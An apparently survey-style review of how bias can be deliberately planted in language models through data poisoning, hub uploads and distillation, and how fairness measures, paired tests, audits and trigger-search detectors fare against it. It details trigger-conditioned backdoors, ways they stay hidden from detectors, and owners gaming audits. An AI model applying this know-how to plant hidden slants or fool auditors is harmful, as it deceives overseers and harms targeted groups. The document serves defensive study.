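# Detecting Bias Injected into Language Models with Fairness Measures and Interpretability Tools

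## What injected bias is and which tools look for it

Injected bias is a slant, or an unequal treatment of groups of people, that someone has deliberately put into a language model, unlike ordinary bias, which comes from the training data without anyone intending it. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who can influence those numbers can influence what the model writes or decides.

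Tools from fairness research and interpretability research might expose an injected bias. Fairness measures are numbers that summarise unequal treatment or stereotyped association in a model. Interpretability tools help researchers study how a model arrives at its outputs, often by reading its internal activity. Researchers built most of these tools with accidental faults in mind, and tests are needed to show whether they also catch deliberate ones.

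### How a model reaches its users, and who can alter it

Developers first put a model through base training, also called pre-training, in which they start from random weights and train on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. The resulting model has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Developers then turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, usually a collection of prompts with good replies. This collection has a very large effect on the model's behaviour, even though it is orders of magnitude smaller than the base-training text, as Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*.

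Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to training data so that the model learns an unwanted behaviour. At the base-training stage, an attacker can do this through the web, since anyone can publish or edit pages that a developer may later collect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The planted behaviour was producing gibberish after a particular string of characters, so the result doesn't establish how many documents it would take to plant a political slant. In a related experiment, where the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German, further training on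 clean text slowly weakened it.

Companies buy much of their fine-tuning data from vendors, who hire contractors or crowdworkers, often thousands of them, to work remotely with little supervision. Chaudhari and colleagues imagine an attacker who has bribed some of these contractors. The attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture and controls only the examples they submit, but a slightly slanted reply can pass for a matter of style. Chaudhari and colleagues call this scenario very realistic. Souly and colleagues, who consider the same route, are more cautious and note that its feasibility is less well studied than that of poisoning web data.

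Developers then upload many finished models to a model hub, a site where anyone can download weights. The largest is Hugging Face, where Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models and traced their family trees. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations, many made by outside developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned from another model accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pre-training for 16%, and models altered at least twice from their source for 7%. Only about 67% of the models that Laufer and colleagues counted had a model card, the page that describes a model's origin, use and risks.

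An uploader can exploit this. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They posted the edited model under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. The demonstration comes from a company that was about to launch a product for proving where models come from. A toxicity benchmark was also unlikely to detect a false fact about the moon, but the result still shows that a general test can reveal little about a narrow edit.

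A model's builder has the most freedom to inject bias. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* that someone who wants to sway public sentiment may build a model and offer it for download. The builder can poison all of the data, whereas an outsider who slips examples into another company's dataset has to keep them few. Earlier studies mostly assumed that 5% or less of the data was poisoned.

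In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" because small models cost less to run. The student can learn the teacher's bias from those answers, even if the student's developers never handle a poisoned example. In one experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues, 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the teacher's fine-tuning data, led the teacher to give biased replies 69.4% of the time on the chosen task, and the student 76.9% of the time.

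The US standards institute NIST (2025) considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because an attacker needs control over training. The real cases it lists, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and Gmail's spam filter, involve systems that kept learning from incoming messages after release.

### Unequal treatment, slanted content and triggers

Injected bias comes in two kinds, which need different tests. One is unequal treatment of groups, which appears when a model makes decisions about people or their words. For example, a filter might flag harmless posts about one religion more often than harmless posts about another. An auditor can test for this by counting the filter's errors for each group on a set of posts with correct labels and known groups.

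Slanted content appears in free text as favouritism towards a brand, country or politician. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a model that summarises a customer's complaint about broken glass and ends by recommending "Gibble Shopping". Free text has no single correct answer, so researchers can't count errors and need some way to score tone. Das and colleagues planted slants about Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion, then had a second language model rate the negativity of each reply from 0 to 10 and divided the rating by 10. The second model has its own biases, which can affect the score.

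Either kind of bias can be always active or planted as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition. The word, phrase, topic or context that activates the backdoor is called the trigger. Some triggers are particular words. In one design that Das and colleagues tested, several words must appear in different parts of the prompt to activate the backdoor. Other triggers are topics, as when the model becomes negative whenever the conversation turns to a certain politician, whatever the wording.

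Whether an audit detects a backdoor depends mainly on how easily the auditor could come up with the trigger. Anyone who asks about the politician will see the slant, even without knowing that a backdoor exists, but nobody will find a combination of three odd words by chance. The bias that Chaudhari and colleagues planted needs no trigger phrase, and the attacker can let it spread over many tasks or confine it to one, such as summarizing product reviews. When the bias is confined, the task itself acts as the trigger, and an audit that never asks for a review summary will miss it.

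### Measuring a gap between groups

A group gap is the difference between two groups in an error rate, an accuracy or an outcome rate. In the formulas for the common gaps, A is the group (0 or 1), Y is the correct label of a post and Ŷ is the model's label, with 1 for "abusive" and 0 for "harmless". P(… | …) is the share of posts with the property before the bar, among those that fit the description after it.

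Demographic parity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) |

Equal opportunity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) |

False positive gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) |

The demographic parity gap compares how often the model flags each group, regardless of whether the flags are correct. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to it. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, so long as the percentages match. A perfect predictor also fails the test when the groups differ in the outcome. The paper proposes comparing error rates instead. Its stricter criterion, equalized odds, requires both the equal opportunity gap and the false positive gap to be zero. The looser one, equal opportunity, applies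 only to cases where Y = 1.

That looser criterion needs care with an abuse filter. Hardt and colleagues had in mind tasks where 1 is the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan, so equal opportunity protected people who deserved a good result. When 1 means "abusive", the same formula compares the share of real abuse the filter catches in each group. Harm to people whose harmless posts are wrongly removed shows up in the false positive gap instead. *Beyond Detection* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses equal opportunity in this form for abuse filters.

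Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in a filter that flags abusive posts. On ordinary text, the filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts from each of two groups. When a post contains the trigger, it wrongly flags 60% of harmless posts from group 1 and still 10% from group 0. Suppose also that a fifth of each group's posts are abusive and that the filter catches 80% of these in both groups, with or without the trigger. On ordinary text, it then flags 24% of all posts from each group: 16% that are abusive and 8% that are harmless. On text with the trigger, it flags 64% of group 1's posts and 24% of group 0's.

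| Measure | Gap on ordinary text | Gap on text with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0 | 40 points |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| False positive | 0 | 50 points |
| Accuracy | 0 | 40 points |

The equal opportunity gap stays at zero by construction here, but it may well change in a real attack. Liang and colleagues planted triggers in one group's harmless posts and relabelled those posts as abusive, and they expected their filter to become more likely to flag that group's abusive posts too. An auditor who reported only the equal opportunity gap would be relying on this side effect to detect the attack.

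The column for ordinary text is a more serious problem for the auditor, because every gap in it is zero. If one in a hundred of group 1's harmless posts contained the trigger, the filter would wrongly flag 10.5% of that group's harmless posts overall. The false positive gap would then be half a percentage point, which only a very large test set could distinguish from chance. If only the attacker uses the trigger, the expected gap on any test set is exactly zero. Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) built real models of this type in *BadFair*. In their leading example the error runs the other way, and the model labels toxic comments about Jewish topics as harmless when the trigger is present. They measure the damage by the accuracy gap, which is the difference between groups in the share of posts the model labels correctly.

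### Tools that look inside, and the access they need

An auditor may find signs of bias inside a model even when its outputs on ordinary text show none. How much the auditor can examine depends on their level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers everything in the model, including its weights and its activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

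Attribution gives each input word a score for how much it contributed to an output. If attribution works, a trigger word should get an unexpectedly high score. An auditor with black-box access can compute scores by deleting or replacing words and measuring how the output changes. Scores can also come from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, but these require white-box access. Casper and colleagues warn that black-box scores are often misleading.

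A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out whether they carry particular information, such as the group a writer belongs to. If no probe can recover the group, that is evidence that the model does not treat the groups differently, and Casper and colleagues consider this sort of evidence stronger than any collection of sample outputs. Recovering the group is weaker evidence of bias, because a model can encode the group without using it in its outputs.

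A sparse autoencoder also works on activations. It is a small network that represents them as a few active features, many of which people can interpret. An auditor can then check whether a feature tied to a brand or an ethnic group is active where neither should matter.

An auditor can compare the suspect model with the original, the trusted version from before the suspected change. The auditor runs the same text through both models and studies the activation difference, which is the suspect model's activations minus the original's. This requires white-box access to both models. A weaker form of comparison needs only the probabilities the models give to words. For example, CleanGen, a defence that Das and colleagues tested, looks for words that the suspect model considers far more probable than a trusted reference model does.

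Someone who downloads a model from a hub has white-box access to it but usually no training data in which to search for poisoned examples. A customer who reaches a model over the internet often has only black-box access. Researchers disagree about how useful black-box access is. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Both points hold, since a gap that an auditor measures from outside is real, but a clean result covers only the inputs the auditor tried.

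### Telling a planted bias from an inherited one

A bias found in an audit was not necessarily injected. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which abuse classifiers were more likely to label tweets in African-American Vernacular English as abusive or offensive, though no attacker was involved. A similar gap in a downloaded filter is a good reason not to use the filter, but it is weak evidence of sabotage.

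Slanted content raises the same problem. Das and colleagues used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which scored 0.13 for negativity on each of the three topics before they altered it, so it was already rather positive about all of them. Their most positive backdoor lowered the score to 0.10. A user who saw only the altered model's output could not know that someone had deliberately lowered the score by 0.03. The negative backdoors, some of which pushed the score above 0.5, would be much harder to mistake for the model's ordinary tone.

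More generally, NIST reports that without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. A learning algorithm treats "posts with this odd word are abusive" like any other pattern, and nothing in the pattern shows that someone planted it. The research behind that result made progress by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Other detectors also need assumptions, either about the shape of the trigger or about the existence of a clean version to compare with.

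The clean version of the model is the most natural baseline to assume, because subtracting its bias removes whatever the suspect model inherited. The difference still includes the effects of every other change, however, and an honest fine-tune for customer service also alters a model. Whether a clean version exists depends on the attacker. Das and colleagues assume a malicious builder who starts from somebody else's pre-trained model, so a clean version exists and an auditor might obtain it, but there is none if the builder poisons the base training.

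## What fairness measures can and cannot detect

An auditor who has no clean version of a model can still compare how the model treats two groups. Larger test sets allow the auditor to detect smaller gaps, because error rates vary less by chance from one sample to the next. Auditors usually fix the risks of a false alarm and a missed gap in advance. For example, a test with a 5% significance level and 80% power will report a gap in 5% of audits of a model that has none, and detect a gap of a specified size in 80% of audits of a model that has one.

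For two error rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation gives the number n of examples needed from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two risks. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts from one group and 15% from the other. The term in square brackets is then 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, the squared difference is 0.0025, and n is about 680. Collecting 680 labelled posts from each group is tedious but feasible. Because the formula divides by the squared difference, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of examples needed.

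### How a trigger dilutes a gap

In the abuse-filter example, the trigger raised group 1's false positive rate from 10% to 60%. If one post in 1,000 contains the trigger, that group's overall rate is only 10.05%, against 10% for group 0. The 50-point gap on posts with the trigger becomes a 0.05-point gap across all posts. According to the formula, detecting a gap that small requires about 5.7 million examples per group.

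Few audits are nearly that large. In a random sample of 1,000 posts from group 1, the chance that none contains the trigger is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. The auditor needs about 3,000 posts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. A single triggered post wouldn't help much, because the filter wrongly flags a tenth of harmless posts anyway and this error would look like the others.

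An auditor who knew the trigger could expose the gap with about a dozen test posts per group by putting the trigger in every post.

### What paired tests gain

Random samples of posts for two groups can differ in other ways, such as how much sarcasm or swearing they contain, which adds noise to the comparison. A paired test removes that noise by changing only the name or group term in a text and comparing the model's decisions on the two versions. Only pairs with different decisions provide evidence of a gap.

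If the rates are again 10% and 15%, and the swap only makes the filter stricter towards the second group, the decisions differ in 5% of pairs, and about 155 pairs are enough for the same significance and power. If the swap makes the filter stricter in 7.5% of pairs and more lenient in 2.5%, the auditor needs about 310 pairs. Both figures are well below 680 examples per group.

Using pairs reduces the required sample far more for the rare trigger. If the filter treats both versions of every ordinary post alike, only pairs with the trigger can differ, so the auditor needs about 15,700 pairs instead of 5.7 million posts per group. The auditor can also use any differing pair to look for the trigger, by deleting words one at a time until the difference disappears. But some pairs must contain the trigger, and with 1,000 pairs the auditor has only a 39% chance of seeing even one different decision.

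Auditors are more likely to detect bias if they test more varied sentences. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) altered a test set to produce many natural sentences similar to the originals, then swapped terms for gender or race in the new sentences. This exposed biases that the original test set did not directly show. A swap can reveal a bias only if it changes the feature the model responds to. Replacing a name leaves the writer's dialect unchanged, for example, so the test would miss a planted bias against that dialect.

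Real models are also less consistent than the idealised filter, which makes differing pairs harder to interpret. In *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023) studied models that decide whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open another. Each test item combined a factual statement with a generalisation about a group, and the right answer was always "leaves open". Models were about 95% accurate on an existing set of such items. Baldini and colleagues then had another language model reword the generalisations, and kept items that at least one of three models got wrong. Average accuracy fell to 57.5%. Some of that drop is due to selecting items that models got wrong, but a fourth model, not used in the selection, also scored only 68.9%.

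Many of the wrong answers were the same for both groups. Given a statement about the wealth gap between Black and white Americans, one model answered that neither group lives in clean and stable households. Baldini and colleagues attribute such errors to brittleness (wrong answers caused by small changes in wording) rather than bias.

A fairness score can hide errors that cancel each other out. On the reworded items about religion, the ELECTRA model made errors in line with a stereotype in 37.83% of cases and errors against it in another 37.83%. The usual score subtracts one from the other, so it was zero even though the model was wrong in about three-quarters of cases. An attacker could get the same result by planting opposite biases in different contexts, which is a good reason to report the two kinds of error separately.

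### When the model's owner can respond to the audit

Someone who downloads a model's weights can test the same model for as long as they like, but a regulator or customer who accesses a model over the internet cannot be sure it stays the same, because the owner can change it.

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a company that answers every audit question truthfully and then switches to another model. Because the auditor could repeat the questions, the new model has to give the same answers to them, but it can answer everything else differently. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate of the demographic parity gap is within a chosen error ε of the true gap for every model the company could switch to.

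Random sampling offers no such guarantee. It can estimate the current gap to within ε using on the order of 1/ε² questions, or about 400 for an error of 5 points. In Yan and Zhang's counterexample, one group has twice that many possible applicants, here 800, and the company can make any combination of decisions about them. The company refuses everyone in the other group. The auditor checks 400 of the 800 and gets a good estimate. The company can then change its decisions on the 400 applicants the auditor never checked, moving the gap by up to 50 points.

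Their own method assumes that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses, such as a linear classifier. The auditor considers every model of that type that fits the answers so far, and picks the next question to narrow the range of these models' gaps. Once the range is no wider than 2ε, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint. No deterministic method needs fewer questions in the worst case. But finding the best next question is computationally intractable, so Yan and Zhang also propose a more practical approximation.

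Flexible models take away this advantage, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* If a type of model can produce any combination of answers, one answer gives no information about the next, and no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. After the audit, the gaps that the company could still switch to cover a range of

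2 − (share of group 1's inputs tested + share of group 0's inputs tested)

A gap can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, so the largest possible range is 2. After an auditor tests a tenth of all possible inputs from each group, the range is still 1.8.

This is a worst case, because the models at the ends of the range accept everyone from one group and nobody from the other outside the tested inputs, and few companies would want to run such a model. Godinot and colleagues also tested 500 configurations of four simple types of model on three tabular datasets. The range was wider for more flexible models and came close to its maximum on two of the datasets. They did not test language models, but these are more flexible still, and nobody can test a tenth of all possible prompts.

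A company can also cheat during the audit by giving the auditor answers from a fairer model than the one its users get. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that the auditor cannot detect this if the company knows which models the auditor would consider plausible, because the company can pick one that is also fair. The paper therefore recommends that auditors collect their own labelled examples and keep them private. For a moderation filter, these could be posts that it clearly should allow. A company that alters its answers to look fair will get some of these examples wrong, and the auditor can detect the manipulation from an unusually high error rate.

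The proof concerns online services, but the advice also applies to downloaded models. An attacker can't change the weights after somebody downloads them, but can read the public fairness benchmarks beforehand and train the model to pass them.

The owner in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) is more devious and falsifies answers depending on how the audit is going. The auditor responds by asking many similar questions and taking the most common answer. This works if the owner falsifies each answer with a probability below one half, and if similar inputs normally get the same decision. Ajarra and Basu tried it on a linear model trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. When each answer had a 40% chance of being falsified, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

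A backdoor that depends on a single word violates the condition about similar inputs, because two posts that differ by one word can get opposite decisions. If only one of the similar questions contained the trigger, the majority vote would discard its answer as noise. Using the majority vote to protect an audit from a lying owner could therefore make the audit worse at finding a trigger.

Some backdoors may be beyond any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no feasible set of queries will reveal. They also proved, under such assumptions, that for certain algorithms that learn from random features, the backdoor can stay hidden even from someone with the weights and training data.

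### How well the measures agree

Many fairness measures score association bias, which is how strongly a model links a group with some idea, such as women with nursing, rather than counting errors or decisions. Some compare the vectors a model computes for the words, and others compare the probabilities it assigns to "he" and "she" in a sentence about a nurse. Auditors can calculate these scores before anyone adapts the model to a task, so they are appealing for checking a model downloaded from a hub. They are useful for detecting an injected bias only if they respond to the harm the attacker intended.

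Early studies gave little reason to expect bias scores to be consistent across test sentences. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) put words for men, women and professions into short template sentences meant to be neutral, such as "This is the …", and scored random sets of ten professions with each template. If the templates measured the same bias, they should have ranked the sets in much the same order, but many of the correlations were weak and some were negative. "There is the …" and "The … is there" disagreed slightly, although they consist of the same words. Scores were more stable across templates when they were computed from the vector for the word itself instead of the vector for the whole sentence.

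Delobelle and colleagues then compared association scores with behaviour on a task. They fine-tuned five models to predict people's professions from their biographies and measured the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference in true positive rates between men and women. One association measure correlated strongly with this gap. Others correlated less strongly, including CrowS-Pairs, a popular set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, since a correlation across five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

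Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, used three measures to score how 13 models associate "he" and "she" with 60 occupations. To measure unequal performance, they compared how accurately each model predicted the words that men and women had chosen to fill in blanks. RoBERTa-base had the fourth-largest score on one association measure but the second-smallest gap in accuracy. DistilBERT had a modest score on the same measure and the largest gap.

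Cabello and colleagues report only whether each correlation is positive or negative. A rough calculation from their published scores, ignoring the direction of the biases, gives correlations of −0.04, −0.03 and 0.19 between the three association measures and the accuracy gap. This supports their claim that the measures are unrelated to the gap in these models, although a sample of 13 can't rule out a moderate correlation.

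They explain the result with a thought experiment. Suppose people in the south often use the word "northern" in complaints, while people in the north hardly use it. A model trained on their posts will associate "northern" with negative feeling. If a developer removes this association, the model becomes less accurate on southerners' complaints and no more accurate on anything northerners write. Association scores measure how a model represents words about a group, while the accuracy gap measures how well it handles text written by that group compared with others. The two are connected only if members of a group use those words differently from everyone else.

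An attacker could therefore create a gap in accuracy between two groups of writers without changing the association scores that an auditor would usually check. The reverse is also possible. Association scores may still be informative about stereotyped text, and Cabello and colleagues recommend work on association bias for that purpose.

### Bias that depends on realistic context

Both studies used BERT and similar models, an older type that fills in missing words. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found a related problem in much larger models that write text, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models decided which job applicants should get an interview. Earlier research had suggested that a simple instruction to avoid bias was enough to remove differences between groups, and this held for simple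 prompts.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, despite the instruction to avoid bias. The differences favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

Nobody is known to have planted this bias, but for an auditor the added context worked much like a trigger. A larger test with the simple prompts would not have revealed the bias. With the right context, about 265 applications per group would be enough to detect the gap if the model invited 50% of one group and 62% of the other. An auditor who copies real users' prompts has a fair chance of finding this kind of bias.

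### Interpreting a changed or unchanged score

An auditor who has both the suspect model and its original can run the same fairness measures on each and compare the results. Some changes will be due to chance. With 20 independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant change even if none has really changed. The auditor should therefore repeat any test that shows a change, using new examples.

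If a change in decisions or error rates persists on fresh examples, the model now treats the groups differently from before. A persistent change in an association score is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the later training altered how the model handles certain words. The auditor still has to check whether the model's decisions or writing changed as a result, and those words can suggest which groups and topics to test next.

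An unchanged score is stronger evidence when the examples are private and resemble real use. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs receives differing decisions, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of pairs from the same source would differ. The trigger in the abuse filter causes a difference in one pair in 2,000, or 0.05%, so it could easily go undetected. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 6,000 pairs with no differences.

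## Experiments with group bias that appears only on a trigger

Researchers have planted this kind of group gap in real models and measured it with and without the trigger. Because they know the trigger, they can compare what an ordinary audit would find with how the model behaves when the backdoor is active. Most of these experiments use classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, so errors are easy to count.

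### A large gap that ordinary tests miss

The clearest results come from Xue and colleagues. Their main task was labeling online comments as toxic or harmless. They poisoned 15% of the training data with a trigger of three tokens (words or parts of words) so that RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, would label toxic comments about Jewish topics as harmless. On comments without the trigger, the poisoned model was almost as accurate as a clean one, and the accuracy gap between the target group and the comparison group rose by only half a point. With the trigger present, the gap was 45.5 points.

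They repeated the experiment with tweets, where the model was meant to label text about women as negative, and with news articles, where it was meant to label articles about Asia as sport. They also used a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Task and target group | Model | Accuracy on ordinary text, clean → poisoned | Gap on ordinary text, clean → poisoned | Gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
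| Toxic comments, Jewish topics | RoBERTa | 89.3% → 88.4% | 2.7 → 3.2 points | 45.5 points |
| Toxic comments, Jewish topics | Llama 3 | 91.5% → 91.2% | 2.0 → 2.1 points | 42.8 points |
| Sentiment of tweets, women | RoBERTa | 86.9% → 85.7% | 3.2 → 4.0 points | 49.1 points |
| Sentiment of tweets, women | Llama 3 | 90.7% → 89.3% | 2.1 → 2.4 points | 55.9 points |
| Topic of news, Asia | RoBERTa | 89.8% → 87.2% | 0.5 → 1.2 points | 78.6 points |
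| Topic of news, Asia | Llama 3 | 90.7% → 90.1% | 0.3 → 0.9 points | 76.5 points |

The poisoned model stays accurate because most of its training examples still have correct labels. It can learn an extra rule about an odd string of tokens without changing how it treats other text, and a routine fairness test doesn't include that string. On ordinary comments, RoBERTa's equal opportunity gap rose from 7.4 to 8.2 points and its demographic parity gap from 14.3 to 18.5. An auditor who had both models might notice the second increase, but one who had only the poisoned model would have little reason to find 18.5 points suspicious, since even a clean model has a large gap on this data.

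Bias without a trigger is much easier to find. Xue and colleagues also tried an earlier attack that only relabels the target group's comments. Accuracy on ordinary comments fell to 71.2%, the accuracy gap reached 75.8 points, and the equal opportunity gap reached 57.9 points.

A standard backdoor, however, creates almost no gap between groups, even on text with the trigger. In an attack called RIPPLES, the trigger made the model give the attacker's chosen label to 98.1% of the target group's comments and 97.9% of the comparison group's, and the accuracy gap was 0.4 points. This model would pass a fairness test on triggered comments even though it lets through almost any toxic comment with the trigger, so an auditor has to check accuracy as well as the gap.

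To limit the effect to one group, Xue and colleagues also put the trigger into the comparison group's comments and left those labels correct, so the model had to learn that the trigger matters only when the topic is Jewish. In the final version, the trigger worked on 91.1% of the target group's comments and 21.8% of the others. With 1% of the data poisoned, the rates were 82.2% and 42.3%, which still produced a gap of 22.6 points.

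### Two experiments with a less certain group effect

*FABLE*, the 2025 version of an earlier preprint by Liang, Cheng and colleagues, describes an attack on filters for abusive language, and is harder to interpret. They put a trigger into harmless posts from a minority group and relabelled them as abusive. They used about 17,000 comments, grouped by race, and about 7,000 tweets, grouped by gender. They tried poisoning between a tenth and all of the minority group's harmless posts, but do not give the share used for their main results.

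With BERT on the comments, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 65.2%. The demographic parity gap rose only from 1.5 to 2.0 points and the equal opportunity gap from 1.7 to 2.0. In the preprint, Liang and colleagues reported standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points for these gaps over five runs, so the increase in the equal opportunity gap is barely larger than the variation between runs.

Anyone who checked overall accuracy would probably reject this filter before running a fairness test. Only 27.4% of the comments are toxic, so a filter that labeled every comment harmless would be right about 72.6% of the time, more often than the poisoned model. The fairness test would be less useful because the test set is small. If the filter flags about a quarter of comments, detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 7,200 comments per group, and the test set had about 3,300 for both groups together.

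The effect was much larger in a version of the classifier trained with a method for reducing bias. Its demographic parity gap on the comments rose from 1.1 to 10.3 points, and its equal opportunity gap rose from 1.5 to 11.9. On the tweets, BERT's equal opportunity gap rose from 11.5 to 19.5 points. An auditor could find gaps of this size with an ordinary breakdown of results by group if the test set was large enough.

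Liang and colleagues report one set of results for each model, without separating results with the trigger from those without it. This matters because a trigger placed in one group's posts can also work on another group's. When Xue and colleagues poisoned only their target group, as FABLE does, the trigger worked on 97.6% of that group's comments and 97.4% of the comparison group's. FABLE's trigger may therefore affect both groups about equally, and the measured gaps may come from the wrong labels in the training data. Liang and colleagues conclude that the attack is hard to detect, but they didn't test any detectors.

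Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, tried to bias models against male actors. They added the sentence "He is a strong actor", or a version with another adjective, to film reviews and labelled those reviews negative. With "powerful" as the adjective and 3% of the training reviews poisoned, BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 91.1% to 90.6%, and it classified every positive review containing the sentence as negative. RoBERTa did the same, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.0%. The attack's success rates are nearly all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that each is based on 33 reviews. If so, even a 100% success rate is compatible with a true rate of about 91%.

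Yavuz and Gursoy call this gender bias, but they did not test the same sentence about a woman. The models may have learned to respond to "powerful", to "actor" or to the whole sentence, whoever it describes, so the size of any gap between men and women is unknown. When they replaced the adjective with "robust", which had not appeared in the trigger sentence during training, BERT and RoBERTa at 3% poisoning still classified every positive IMDb review as negative. This is weak evidence of a general bias, because the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

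The experiment shows how much an auditor's wording can matter. When Yavuz and Gursoy had another model paraphrase the IMDb reviews after adding the trigger, the attack's success rate fell to between 5% and 16% for BERT and RoBERTa at poisoning rates of 3% or more. Paraphrased test sets help auditors find ordinary biases, but paraphrasing could remove the phrase that activates a planted one.

### Detectors that search for the trigger

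Trigger-search detectors try to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger. They need white-box access and a few clean examples with correct labels. They insert a placeholder into the examples and use gradients to adjust it until the model gives all of them one chosen label, then repeat this for each label. If a short string of words can force almost any text to the same label, the model probably has a backdoor.

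Two well-known detectors carry out this search differently. PICCOLO adjusts the vector of one unknown word and then looks for real words that resemble it. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US research programme on backdoors, PICCOLO flags a model that is unusually sensitive to any of the likely trigger words. It doesn't try to recover the exact trigger. Its developers evaluated it on 3,839 models, about half of them with backdoors.

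DBS starts with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and gradually concentrates the weight so that the result corresponds to actual tokens (*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, 2024). If the search gets stuck on a poor solution, DBS loosens the mixture and tries again. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022), Shen, Liu and colleagues tested DBS on more than 1,600 models, and it outperformed four other methods.

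Xue and colleagues ran both detectors on RoBERTa models trained on the toxic comments. For each of three attacks, they made 50 clean and 50 poisoned models and gave the detectors 20 clean comments per label.

| Attack | PICCOLO: poisoned models found | PICCOLO: clean models flagged | DBS: poisoned models found | DBS: clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES, affecting all groups | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
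| Sentence structure as trigger, affecting all groups | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| BadFair, affecting one group | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

For the backdoor limited to one group, PICCOLO had an overall accuracy of 54% and DBS had 58%. A detector that labeled every model clean would have scored 50%.

The search fails because the detector accepts only triggers that work on nearly every comment, while the real trigger works on 91.1% of the target group's comments and 21.8% of the rest. If half of the detector's sample belongs to the target group, the real trigger changes only about 56% of labels. If a fifth does, it changes about 36%. The detector would therefore reject the real trigger even if it found it. The auditor could lower the threshold, but this would produce more false alarms because some words strongly affect even a clean model.

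The training data also weakens the link between trigger and label that the detectors rely on. In a standard attack, the trigger always comes with the attacker's label. Here it also appears in the comparison group's comments with their correct labels, so it predicts the label well only in combination with the group.

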